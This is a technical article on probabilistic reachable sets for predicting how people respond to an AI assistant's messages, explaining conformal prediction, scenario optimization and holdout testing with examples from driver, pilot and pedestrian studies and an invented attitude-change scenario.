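# Probabilistic reachable sets for human responses to an AI that chooses its own inputs

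## What a probabilistic reachable set of human responses promises

A reachable set contains every state a system could get to within a certain time, given where it starts and what can act on it. Control engineers compute these sets before a machine runs to check, for example, that a car cannot drift into the wrong lane or a drone into a wall. A probabilistic reachable set is a looser version that should contain the future state with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. Researchers also compute these sets for people, mostly pedestrians and drivers near an automated vehicle, because a machine that plans around people has to predict roughly how they will react. In principle, the same method applies to a person talking to an AI assistant, where the state might be how strongly that person holds an opinion.

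The stated probability has to be over people, the AI's actions, or the data used to build the set. Most of the confusion about these sets comes from leaving this unstated.

### The response model and its reachable set

Reachability analysis needs a rule for how the state moves from one step to the next. For a person reacting to an AI, the rule is

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t, u_t, w_t).$$

Here y is the state, the measured quantity of interest. The input u is whatever the AI does to the person at that step, such as sending a message or making a recommendation. The noise w is everything else that affects the person. The function f is the response model, which engineers usually learn from data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this equation for a pedestrian near a self-driving car. The pedestrian's next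 position depends on their current position, the car's position, how the car accelerates or steers, and a noise term that represents the pedestrian's intentions.

The case studies are a quadcopter and a car with a pedestrian, so applying the method to attitudes is an extrapolation. It assumes that one score, the latest message and some noise are enough to describe what happens next. This assumption is much stronger for a person's opinion than for a pedestrian's position.

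Given a set of starting states Y₀, a set U of permitted inputs and a set W of possible noise values, the reachable set after T steps is

$$\mathcal{R}_T = \{\, y_T : y_0 \in Y_0,\; u_t \in U,\; w_t \in W \text{ at every step} \,\}.$$

For people, a reachable set that includes every possible response is usually correct but useless. Someone will eventually swing from one end of an attitude scale to the other for reasons unconnected with the assistant, and that possibility alone makes the whole scale reachable. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, make the same point about machines: Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the reachable set fills the entire space. Even when the noise does have a limit, planning for its worst value means planning for an event that almost never happens.

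So they let the set leave out the improbable states. A probabilistic reachable set, in their definition, is any set R for which

$$\Pr(y_T \in R) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } y_0 \in Y_0 \text{ and every sequence of inputs from } U.$$

The number α is the permitted probability of a miss, meaning a response outside the set. (Liu and colleagues write δ instead.) Many sets satisfy the definition, since enlarging a valid set leaves it valid. The whole 0–100 scale, for example, is a valid set for any attitude, but only small sets are useful.

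The definition applies to a single time, T. A set that contains the state with 90% probability at each of ten steps may contain the whole path with much lower probability. If misses at different steps were independent, the whole path would stay inside only about 35% of the time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by measuring the largest prediction error along the entire path, so that a single probability covers all of it.

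### Two readings of the guarantee

The term "probabilistic reachable set" is used for sets with either of two guarantees. Under an average-input guarantee, the response lies in the set with probability 1−α when inputs come from the same distribution as in the data. Under an every-input guarantee, the response lies in the set with probability 1−α whichever permitted input the AI picks. An engineer who reports that a set contains a user's response with probability 90% could mean either guarantee.

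Liu and colleagues' definition is the every-input kind. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare methods that deliver the average kind. These methods assign probability distributions to the starting states and disturbances, sample the resulting end states, and count a miss when a fresh end state sampled the same way falls outside the set. If the AI's messages are among the disturbances, the resulting probability is an average over messages, weighted by how often the sampling produced each one. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* (2018) gives an older definition for a linear system driven only by random disturbances. The two kinds coincide there because the system has no free input to choose.

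Two inputs are enough to pull them apart. Let an assistant have a plain message and an emotional one, and let 90% of the conversations in the data contain the plain message. After the plain message, users' attitudes always move by between 0 and 5 points. After the emotional message they always move by more than 8. Now take the set "a change of between 0 and 5 points". Its coverage, the probability that the response falls inside it, is

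$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 90\%.$$

The average-input guarantee holds exactly at α = 0.1. The every-input guarantee fails because the set misses every response to the emotional message, so an assistant that sent only that message would have zero coverage. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, since the example contains no sampling error.

Statisticians know this problem well, though they usually study it for groups of people rather than messages. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with a 5% error rate overall, but 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with the 5% figure. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but could still be wrong for every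 patient under 25. An important difference for AI is that an assistant chooses its messages, whereas the doctor has no control over patients' ages.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, bounds how uneven coverage can be across inputs when the average holds. The bound comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. Here the quantity is the miss probability at each input, whose mean is at most α. For any share s between 0 and 1, inputs with coverage below 1 − α/s therefore make up at most a share s of the calibration distribution, the distribution of people, inputs and responses behind the data. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.2, at most 20% of inputs can have coverage below 50%. Up to 10% can have no coverage at all, and the two-message example reaches that limit.

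The coverage of real predictors tends to vary less across inputs than in the worst case. Colombo also gives a bound that tightens as the variance of coverage across inputs falls, and estimated that variance for four prediction methods on four public datasets at α = 0.05. The averages lay between 0.007 and 0.015. If the variance is 0.01, at most 5% of inputs could have coverage below about 51%, whereas the Markov bound allows 5% of inputs to have no coverage at all. But none of the datasets records people's reactions to an AI (they cover images, forest cover, crime rates and aerofoil noise), and each local coverage figure averages over only about log n neighbouring points. Both bounds also measure the share of inputs under the calibration distribution, and a new policy (the rule by which the AI chooses inputs) may constantly use an input that was rare in that distribution.

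We can get the every-input guarantee directly when the menu of inputs is short. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that calibrating separately for each input gives the required coverage for each, provided that each input appears in the data often enough. At α = 0.1, an input with fewer than nine examples has an unbounded set.

Guaranteeing coverage at each input does not work over a continuous range of inputs without further assumptions. Any method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must include each conceivable response with probability at least 1−α, whatever the data. On an attitude scale, the set would have to cover nearly the whole scale nearly every time. This is because responses could jump at one exact input that no calibration conversation contained, and a method with no assumptions about the distribution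 has to allow for that jump.

Requiring coverage only in subgroups above a certain size helps little. If a set misses at most a fraction αs of all responses, it misses at most a fraction α within any subgroup that makes up a share s of the population. So for 90% coverage in every tenth of the population, an engineer can build a set with 99% coverage overall, which will tend to be wide. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method does essentially better than this crude approach. Liu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for every input, but only by assuming limits on how sharply f can respond and how heavy the tails of the noise can be.

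### A running example

This example and its numbers are invented. An assistant discusses a policy question with its users. Each conversation contains one message of persuasive intensity u, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the recorded data. The response is the change in the user's attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. The response model predicts a change of 4u, which is 2 points for a message of intensity 0.5 and 4 points for the strongest message in the data. The engineers have another 199 conversations, each with a different user, and they set α = 0.1.

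From these conversations they compute a single number q, and the set for a message of intensity u is the interval from 4u − q to 4u + q. They can then claim an average-input guarantee: if a new user comes from the same population and the message intensity is again drawn from the uniform distribution, the change in attitude lies within q of 4u with probability at least 90%.

Because u is uniform, a share of inputs is a length on the line from 0 to 1. The claim therefore holds as long as the misses cover no more than a tenth of that line, wherever they fall. If they all fell between 0.9 and 1.0, the set could fail for all of the most persuasive messages and still be right 90% of the time.

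### Calibration data and exchangeability

The 199 conversations are the calibration data. The engineers use the responses recorded in them to compute the size of the set, but did not use them to fit the model. If the engineers had estimated the 4 in 4u from the same conversations, the model would already be fitted to those responses, so its errors on them would be unusually small, which would make q unusually small as well.

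The guarantee assumes that the new conversation and the 199 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If all 200 were shuffled and their labels removed, nothing in the data would reveal which was new. The new conversation's prediction error is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it is among the 180 smallest with probability 180/200, or 90%. Ties between errors can only raise this probability. The coverage holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model has large errors, which make q large and the set wide.

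Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of sampling without replacement from a fixed list, where each draw changes what is left but every order is equally likely. In the running example, the condition would fail if the calibration users were paid volunteers and the new user was not, or if a few talkative users supplied most of the conversations. A change in the assistant's behaviour can also break it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that data on pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a scene in which the car accelerates.

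### Coverage on average, or for the sample in hand

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, which is easier to overlook, because the argument from ranks treats the calibration sample as random along with the new user. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, show what it would take to observe such a guarantee. They simulated a robot with noisy sensors, aimed for 95% coverage, and repeated the entire procedure 500 times, each time with a fresh calibration sample and one fresh test case. The set held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of repetitions, for calibration samples of 100, 500 and 1,000. Engineers with a deployed assistant, however, calibrate once and keep using the resulting q.

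If the 200 conversations are independent draws from one distribution and prediction errors do not tie, we can calculate exactly how the coverage from that one q varies across calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With n = 199 and α = 0.1, its parameters are 180 and 20, so its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points. Slightly under half of all calibration samples would give the engineers a set with true coverage below 90%, and about one in twenty would give them less than roughly 86%. The engineers cannot tell from their own sample whether it is one of those with low coverage.

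The remedy is a guarantee with two parameters, which Vovk worked out for this family of methods:

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\big(\text{coverage of the resulting set} \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here δ is the probability that the calibration data were so unrepresentative that the set covers too few responses. With δ = 0.05, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the particular set they computed covers at least 90% of responses. This requires a somewhat wider set, because they must aim above 90% to allow for unrepresentative data.

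This version requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose the population consists of exactly 200 people with fixed responses, and the engineers pick 199 of them at random for calibration. The order is random, so the responses are exchangeable and the averaged guarantee holds. But once the 199 are known, only one person is left, and that person's response is either in the set or outside it. Coverage for that calibration sample is therefore either 100% or zero, whatever δ the engineers choose.

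A smaller δ protects only against an unlucky draw of conversations. The coverage in the formula still averages over the distribution of u in those conversations, so even at 99.9% confidence the engineers would have only an average-input guarantee.

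## Choosing the response measure, the model and the calibration data

The guarantee holds only for people and inputs like those in the calibration data. Before engineers compute a set, they therefore have to decide which response to measure and when, which response model to use, whom to recruit, and what policy the AI follows while they collect the data. The human studies that can guide these decisions are small and concern drivers, pilots and pedestrians.

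### What to measure, and when

A set covers the quantity that the engineers recorded. If they care about a different quantity, they need a further argument to connect the two. Chang and Ahmed (2026) raise this problem for automated driving in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*. Most methods in that field calibrate a set for the positions of other road users, although what matters is how much room the car will have (its clearance). Chang and Ahmed therefore calibrated the clearance by recording how far the planner had overestimated it in each driving session. With α = 0.1, their lower limit on clearance held in 93.3% to 96.7% of held-out sessions, depending on how the planner summarised its predictions.

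Engineers can rarely record an attitude directly. Suppose they want to know whether the assistant in the running example changes what its users believe, and they measure belief with a slider from 0 to 100 at the end of the conversation. A user may move the slider just to be agreeable, and may hold their old view again the next morning. Preferences raise the same difficulty, because a click shows what someone picked from the options on the screen, which may not be what they would want on reflection. Good coverage is no evidence that the slider is a good measure, because a set calibrated on slider scores will contain 90% of them either way. To check the slider, the engineers would have to compare it with something else for at least some users, such as their answer to the same question a week later or a choice that requires them to give something up.

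The slider also has two smaller problems. If a user's answers would vary by several points between two occasions with no conversation in between, no response model can make q much smaller than that variation. Users who leave before the slider appears are missing from the data, so the guarantee covers only the kind of user who stays.

The horizon, or how far ahead to predict, is a compromise because sets usually grow with it. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Volvo's City Safety system, which computes everywhere the car could be in the next half second and checks for obstacles there. This works below 35 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the set becomes so large that the system would keep interfering with the driver. The studies below predict between about two and nine seconds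 ahead, so they are little help in choosing a horizon for attitudes. A set calibrated on responses at the end of a conversation has no guaranteed coverage of responses a month later.

### Reachable sets for drivers and pilots

Driggs-Campbell and colleagues collected 1,000 sample lane changes from ten people in a driving simulator, on a two-lane road with one to three other cars. They wanted the smallest region that contained most of the recorded paths. Their program draws an upper and a lower edge around the paths and gives each path i a variable b, equal to 1 if the path must lie inside and 0 if the program may ignore it:

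$$\min_{\bar x,\,\underline x,\,b}\ \text{area}(\bar x,\underline x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline x \le x_i \le \bar x \ \text{ whenever } b_i=1,\qquad \sum_i b_i \ge (1-\alpha)N.$$

This is a mixed-integer linear program, because each b is a whole number while the edges can take any value. It rejects as outliers the paths whose removal shrinks the region most. Choosing which four of 100 paths to reject took 0.04 seconds, compared with 311 seconds for trying every combination.

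They solved the program separately for lane keeping and lane changing, using the driver's turn signal to mark the moment of decision. Then they counted how many validation paths fell inside each region. The sizes in the table are relative to a generic region for a car travelling at its current speed.

| Fitting paths kept | Lane keeping: validation paths inside | Lane keeping: size | Lane changing: validation paths inside | Lane changing: size |
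|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 0.36 | 84% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.28 | 68% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.21 | 66% | 0.49 |

A region that held 90% of the paths used to draw it held only about 70% of the others. Some of these misses may come from assigning a path to the wrong mode, but a gap in this direction is expected anyway because the program drew the region around the fitting paths. The share of fitting paths inside the region is therefore not a measure of its coverage. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes a similar limit in methods that look for the smallest uncertainty sets consistent with all measurements, which establish containment only on the data used for fitting.

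The choice of which paths to reject matters too. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their program removes paths with extreme steering first and favours paths that slow down. Emergency swerves are therefore among the first paths it removes, although a safety engineer would probably most want to keep them. Applied to attitude scores, the same program would tend to drop the users with the largest swings.

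Another approach keeps the known physics of the car and estimates only what the driver might do. In *Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems*, Govindarajan, Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy (2017) treat the driver's behaviour as a bounded disturbance. They fit the bounds to driving data and compute the reachable set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method that finds every state a system can reach under bounded inputs. In their lane-changing example, the method achieved over 85% accuracy and scored under 25% on their measure of risk. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) objects that such a set applies only to the starting configurations in its data and not, for example, when two vehicles approach each other from a new angle.

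Shih therefore trained a model that predicts a person's next action from the relative position of the two vehicles. Eight participants, aged 20 to 27 and recruited on a university campus, each steered a simulated vehicle around a robot vehicle in 50 tasks. They could turn left, turn right or go straight. The best of three classifiers predicted the action correctly 69.75% of the time when distance was its only measure of danger. Adding two safety values from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which express how close each vehicle is to an unavoidable collision, raised this to 78.67%.

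Shih used the action model to build five nested sets for the next two seconds. In one example, they contained 75.2%, 77.1%, 77.3%, 77.5% and 100% of the recorded paths. The outermost set must contain every path because it allows every turn the vehicle can make. The three sets in between contain only slightly more paths than the innermost one, probably because participants could only steer fully or not at all, so a slightly wider steering range includes few new actions. These percentages do not account for sampling error.

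In *Data-driven Forward Stochastic Reachability Analysis for Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Choi, Byeon and Hwang (2023) modelled people landing a simulated multi-rotor aircraft by one of two routes. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the pilots' control inputs and the aircraft's states. Their method put most of the probability on the route the pilot was flying, while two earlier methods gave sets that included both routes. However, they fitted the model to 145 flights and kept only five for validation. Five flights are too few to support a claim of 95% coverage, because a set with true coverage of 80% would contain all five about a third of the time. They extended the method to nonlinear systems in *Data-Driven Closed-Loop Reachability Analysis* (2025) and again reported more accurate sets than existing algorithms gave.

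### Attitudes and preferences

A limited search found no comparable study of attitudes, preferences or choices. The work with the closest terminology is on recommender systems, but "reachability" there usually means something else. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019), for example, studies which items a user could get the system to recommend, not which states the user could end up in.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of changing preferences into those borrowed from existing research, such as psychology or opinion dynamics (the study of how people's opinions change as they interact), and those learned from data. Either kind could serve as f in the response model, but neither has a limit comparable to a car's maximum turning rate. Shih's outermost set is useful because a vehicle can only turn so far in two seconds, but the corresponding set for an attitude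 is the whole scale.

A borrowed model also brings assumptions about how people behave. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, warn that wrong prior beliefs about a person lead to wrong predictions and less safe plans. Calibrating on fresh responses would keep average coverage right, but it would not show the engineers which inputs lead to wrong predictions.

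### People, not turns, are the independent cases

Shih recorded eight participants five times a second through 50 ten-second tasks each, which produced about 20,000 records but only 400 tasks. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) has an even larger gap between the number of samples and the number of people. It used data augmentation to turn a little over 300 collision-avoidance runs by four drivers into 31 million training samples. Datasets like these may be enough to fit a model, but they provide little evidence about how someone new would behave.

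Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, illustrate the problem using children grouped into classrooms. Reordering the classrooms, or the children within a classroom, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Swapping individual children between classrooms changes it, because classmates tend to be alike, so ordinary exchangeability fails. Conversations have the same structure, with turns grouped by user as children are grouped by classroom.

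Suppose the engineers in the running example had recorded 20 turns from each of 50 users and, as an extreme case, that the model makes the same error on every turn by a given user. The 1,000 errors are then 50 numbers, each repeated 20 times. At α = 0.1 the usual calculation sets q to the 901st smallest error, which is the 46th smallest of the 50 numbers. Coverage for new users is exactly what 50 independent cases would give, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration samples. True coverage would fall below 85% in about one sample in nine. Engineers who believed they had 1,000 independent cases would expect a standard deviation of 1 point and would think coverage below 85% practically impossible.

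Real users are less consistent than this, so 20 turns from one person carry more information than one turn. How much more depends on how similar that person's turns are, which the engineers do not know in advance. Unless they make an assumption about this similarity, 1,000 turns from 50 people count as only 50 independent cases.

The method of Lee and colleagues gives each of K calibration users the same total weight, 1/(K + 1), and divides it equally among that user's turns. A user with 200 turns then counts no more than a user with two. The resulting set covers a turn from a new user with probability at least 1−α and, if errors from different users never tie, at most

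$$1-\alpha+\frac{2}{K+1}.$$

For 50 users and α = 0.1, the upper limit is about 94%. Recording more turns from the same users does not bring it closer to 90%.

This guarantee requires one user's turns to be exchangeable, which is doubtful when a conversation builds towards something. Even if they are not, the guarantee holds for a turn picked at random from a new user's conversation. To make a claim about every turn, the engineers can calibrate on each user's largest error. Chang and Ahmed do this for driving sessions, and their proof allows any dependence within a session. Calibrating on the largest errors makes the set wider, but their experiment could not show how much wider because each session contributed only one planning decision.

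*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predicting for someone already in the data from predicting for someone new. An assistant with a long record of one user could calibrate on that user's own turns if old and new turns are exchangeable. Shih similarly trained a separate model for each participant. A set for new users needs data from more people, and they have to resemble the assistant's future users. Eight young adults from one campus are a poor basis for a claim about the public, however many tasks each completes. Simulated users are easy to generate and can help find responses that fall outside the set, but coverage measured on them may not hold for real people.

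### Splitting the data by mode or subgroup

People who are about to do different things need different reachable sets, because a single set built from their pooled data has to cover all of their behaviors. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023), Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues split recorded paths from a large intersection in Tianjin into seven modes, including crossing to the left, crossing straight ahead and crossing illegally. To predict where a pedestrian would go, they used only paths with the same mode, a similar heading and a nearby starting point.

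For a pedestrian at one corner, the set for crossing right had about a fifth of the area of the set built from unsplit data, and the set for crossing straight ahead had about a tenth. Not all of this reduction comes from splitting the data by mode, because the unsplit method also ignored the pedestrian's heading.

Coverage also fell. More than a few seconds ahead, the split sets contained the pedestrian's true position about 91% of the time, compared with about 98% for the unsplit sets. Yet Söderlund and colleagues prove that their sets contain every reachable position. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of method deterministic, meaning that it should enclose every path consistent with the data and with a limit on the noise. A 9% miss rate therefore implies that at least one assumption was false. The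 proof assumes that every mode label is correct and that the recorded velocities span everything a pedestrian in that mode might do, and the second assumption becomes harder to meet with every split.

Some modes had hardly any usable data. For illegal crossings that began in the middle of a crosswalk, the area of the set averaged 750 over 20 runs with a standard deviation of 2,242, which Söderlund and colleagues attributed to too few paths or paths that differed too much. A car's planner especially needs a good prediction in this case. The mode labels are also a problem because they depend partly on where the pedestrian went afterwards, and Söderlund and colleagues left a classifier that recognises the mode in advance for future work.

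If the engineers in the running example split the 199 users into ten groups of about 20, q for each group is the second-largest of 20 errors, and the standard deviation of coverage rises from about 2 percentage points to about 6. In return, they get a separate guarantee for each group. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes this form of coverage as a practical compromise between an average over everyone and a guarantee for each individual case. A split is worth making if the groups respond differently and each still has enough people. The engineers must be able to tell which group a new user belongs to before the user responds, and they should fix the groups before they look at the calibration errors.

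### The policy behind the data

In the studies of drivers and pilots, the machine does very little. Shih's robot drove straight to its goal every time, and participants knew it would not avoid them. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the pilot alone controlled the aircraft. The "input" in these papers is usually the person's own steering, not something an AI does to them. These studies are therefore evidence about how people move, but only weak evidence about how people respond when a machine changes its behaviour.

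That difference can invalidate a set. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticises an earlier method that calibrated its sets on simulated crowds with no robot present. Once a robot joins, people adjust to it, and each new robot plan changes the distribution of their movements. Engineers should therefore collect calibration data under the policy they intend to deploy. Chang and Ahmed apply this strictly by fixing the whole procedure before calibration, including how the planner generates and ranks its options and what it does when none is acceptable. For an assistant, the equivalent would include the model version, its instructions, the sampling settings and any output filter.

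When the policy changes, old data can remain useful if the engineers know how likely each recorded input was under the old policy. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for the new distribution of inputs using the likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* notes that this correction uses known ratios. The old policy's probability is easiest to record when the AI acts.

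The overall frequency of a message cannot replace its probability given the user's state. Suppose an assistant sends an emotional message in 10% of conversations. A fifth of users seem upset, and they receive the message with probability 0.4, while calm users receive it with probability 0.025. A new policy sends it to every user with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio for the emotional message is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for upset users and 0.5/0.025 = 20 for calm users. Someone who knew only the overall frequency would use 0.5/0.1 = 5 for both groups, which gives far too little weight to the few calm users who received the message.

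The probability that a language model writes a given message is the product of the probabilities of the message's tokens, the pieces of text the model generates one at a time. Engineers can save this probability as the model writes, but they may be unable to recover it after replacing the model or changing its sampling settings. For long messages, the ratio of the probabilities under two policies can also be very large or very small. If the assistant first picks a type of message and then writes it, recording the probability of the type gives less extreme ratios, but these are correct only if the new policy writes each type the same way the old one did.

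Some inputs have no usable ratio. If the old policy never sent emotional messages to calm users, the denominator is zero and the data contain no responses to reweight. Engineers who expect to need those responses can let the assistant choose at random from a wider range of messages in a small share of conversations. This would mean testing persuasive messages on real users to learn their effects, which needs its own justification.

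## Computing the set by scenario optimization, holdout testing or conformal prediction

Once the engineers have the data, they need a set and evidence that it misses at most a fraction α of responses. Scenario optimization produces both from the same samples. Holdout testing counts a finished set's misses on fresh samples, while conformal prediction uses fresh samples to choose the set's size.

All of them assume that future people and inputs come from the distribution behind the samples, so they give average-input guarantees only.

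### The smallest set that contains every sample

Scenario optimization begins with a choice of shape, such as an interval or an ellipse. The engineers then compute the smallest set of that shape that contains all N recorded responses. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a paper about an open-source toolbox for such problems, write the interval case as a linear program. With centre c and half-width w, it is

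$$\min_{c,\,w}\ w\quad\text{subject to}\quad c-w\le e_i\le c+w,\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

In the running example, eᵢ can be the prediction error in conversation i, which is the observed change in attitude minus 4u. If the errors range from −4 to 5, the program returns c = 0.5 and w = 4.5.

Only the two most extreme conversations affect this answer. Without either of them the interval would shrink, whereas removing any of the others changes nothing. A sample whose removal changes the answer is a support sample, or "support scenario" in most papers. If the problem is convex and has d adjustable parameters, there are at most d support samples, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes. (Convex means, roughly, that a mixture of two acceptable parameter settings is also acceptable.)

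Because of this limit, a set computed from old responses also tends to contain new ones. Suppose a new response falls outside the set computed from N old ones. If we solve the problem again with all N + 1 responses, the new one must be a support sample, because removing it would change the solution. At most d of the N + 1 responses can be support samples, and the new one is no more likely than the others to be among them. The probability that a new response falls outside the set, averaged over possible samples, is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

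The full theorem adds a confidence level. The set misses at most a fraction α of responses, with probability at least 1−δ over the samples, if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}\le\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing fewer than d misses in N tries when each try misses with probability α. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) lists the assumptions: independent samples, a convex problem, and a single best solution with probability one. The samples can come from a distribution of any shape.

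An interval has d = 2. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 64 samples are enough:

$$0.9^{64}+64\times0.1\times0.9^{63}\approx0.0012+0.0084=0.0096.$$

With 63 samples the sum is 0.0105, which is slightly too large. This calculation is exact for an interval around errors that never tie, because there are always two support samples. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) states more generally that the theorem holds with equality when the number of support samples always equals its maximum, and is conservative otherwise.

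A much smaller δ requires relatively few extra samples, because the required number N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out. Going from δ = 0.01 to one in a million raises N from 64 to 159. Reducing α increases N faster, and halving it to 0.05 roughly doubles N, from 64 to 130.

The engineers could also let the set depend on the message and fit all its parameters at once. They would choose a lower edge a₀ + a₁u and an upper edge b₀ + b₁u that contain every response between them, with the smallest possible average distance between the two lines. This fit has four parameters and needs 97 conversations for the same α and δ. The engineers don't need separate data to estimate the 4 in 4u, because the theorem already accounts for the fitting. More flexible shapes need more data, and fitting many of them, including most neural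 networks, is not a convex problem.

### Leaving some samples out

A set that must contain every sample is sensitive to outliers. One user whose attitude moves by 40 points for unrelated reasons would determine the set's width for everyone. Engineers can discard such users, but keeping 90% of the samples does not give 90% coverage, as the lane-change regions of Driggs-Campbell and colleagues showed.

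Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak set out the version of the theorem that permits discarding. The engineers remove k samples, each of which must make the solution better when it goes. The guarantee holds if

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}\le\delta.$$

The factor in front accounts for choosing which samples to remove after looking at them, and it grows with d. With the 199 conversations of the running example, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the engineers may discard up to three conversations for the four-parameter band, six for the interval, and ten if the only parameter is the radius of an interval centred on the prediction. These limits are all well below 19, the number they could discard if they only had to keep 90% of the conversations.

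Wooding and colleagues' toolbox offers another way to deal with outliers. It adds a penalty for each sample outside the set, proportional to the sample's distance from the set, and balances these penalties against the set's size. The engineers then don't know in advance how many samples will fall outside, so they need a bound they can calculate afterwards.

### Using the support samples after solving

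The theorems above rely on d, the largest possible number of support samples, but the actual number may be much smaller. The after-the-fact bound, which its developers call "wait-and-judge", uses the number s found in the solution. With a penalty for outliers, every sample left outside counts towards s. Wooding and colleagues give the bound as follows. For s below N, find the t between 0 and 1 that solves

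$$\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{i=s}^{N-1}\binom{i}{s}t^{\,i-s}=\binom{N}{s}t^{\,N-s}.$$

With probability at least 1−δ, the set then misses at most a fraction 1−t of responses.

Suppose a shape has 20 parameters and the engineers fit it to 200 samples with δ = 0.01. The ordinary convex theorem bounds the miss rate at about 15%. If they find only five support samples, the after-the-fact bound is about 8%.

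It is a poor choice for the plain interval, where s is always 2 and waiting to see it adds no information. Because the formula has to be valid for every possible s, the bound for 64 samples would be 16% instead of 10%, and getting down to 10% would take 107 samples.

Ties need care when the response is an attitude slider that records whole numbers. If two users share the largest error, removing either one leaves the interval unchanged, so a check that removes one sample at a time would count neither. Wooding and colleagues avoid this by defining s through a list of samples that reproduces the solution but would no longer do so if any sample were removed. Such a list must include one of the two tied users. Their toolbox also computes a lower bound on the miss rate, which can fail when there are ties, but the upper bound remains valid.

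### Testing a finished set on fresh samples

For a holdout test, engineers build the set in any way they like, fix it, and count how many of M fresh samples fall outside. If they see k misses, their upper bound on the true miss rate is the largest a for which seeing k or fewer misses would still have probability at least δ:

$$\bar a=\max\Big\{a:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{M}{j}a^j(1-a)^{M-j}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

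The true miss rate exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. The theorem requires only independent test samples, so the set can come from a neural network or even guesswork.

With no misses, the sum is (1−a)^M. Since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097, 44 fresh samples without a miss establish α = 0.1 with δ = 0.01. A single miss among the 44 raises the bound to about 14%, and the engineers would have needed 64 samples to tolerate one miss at α = 0.1. The 44 samples are in addition to the data used to build the set, while scenario optimization uses its 64 samples both to build the set and to establish the bound, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

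*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares this test with the after-the-fact bound on two simulated systems, using 3,000 samples for each method and a δ of one in a billion. For the Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables and can behave chaotically, fitting the set on 1,500 samples and testing it on the other 1,500 gave a bound of 1.8%. The after-the-fact bound, which used all 3,000 samples for fitting, was 3.5%. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the best split between fitting and testing samples gave 1.9%, and the after-the-fact bound was 5.1%.

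The test was also much faster, taking 10 to 15 seconds instead of about 22 minutes for the oscillator, and less than a minute instead of 5.5 hours for the quadrotor. Most of the difference comes from the search for support samples, which requires solving the problem again without each sample in turn.

Very uneven splits did badly. On the oscillator, testing on only ten samples gave a bound of 87%, and fitting on only ten gave 78%. The best split differed between the two systems, and picking it after seeing the results lowers the confidence in the bound. With nine splits and δ at one in a billion, this hardly matters, but at δ = 0.01 the combined probability of failure could be as high as 9%. Engineers with a few hundred conversations should therefore fix the split beforehand.

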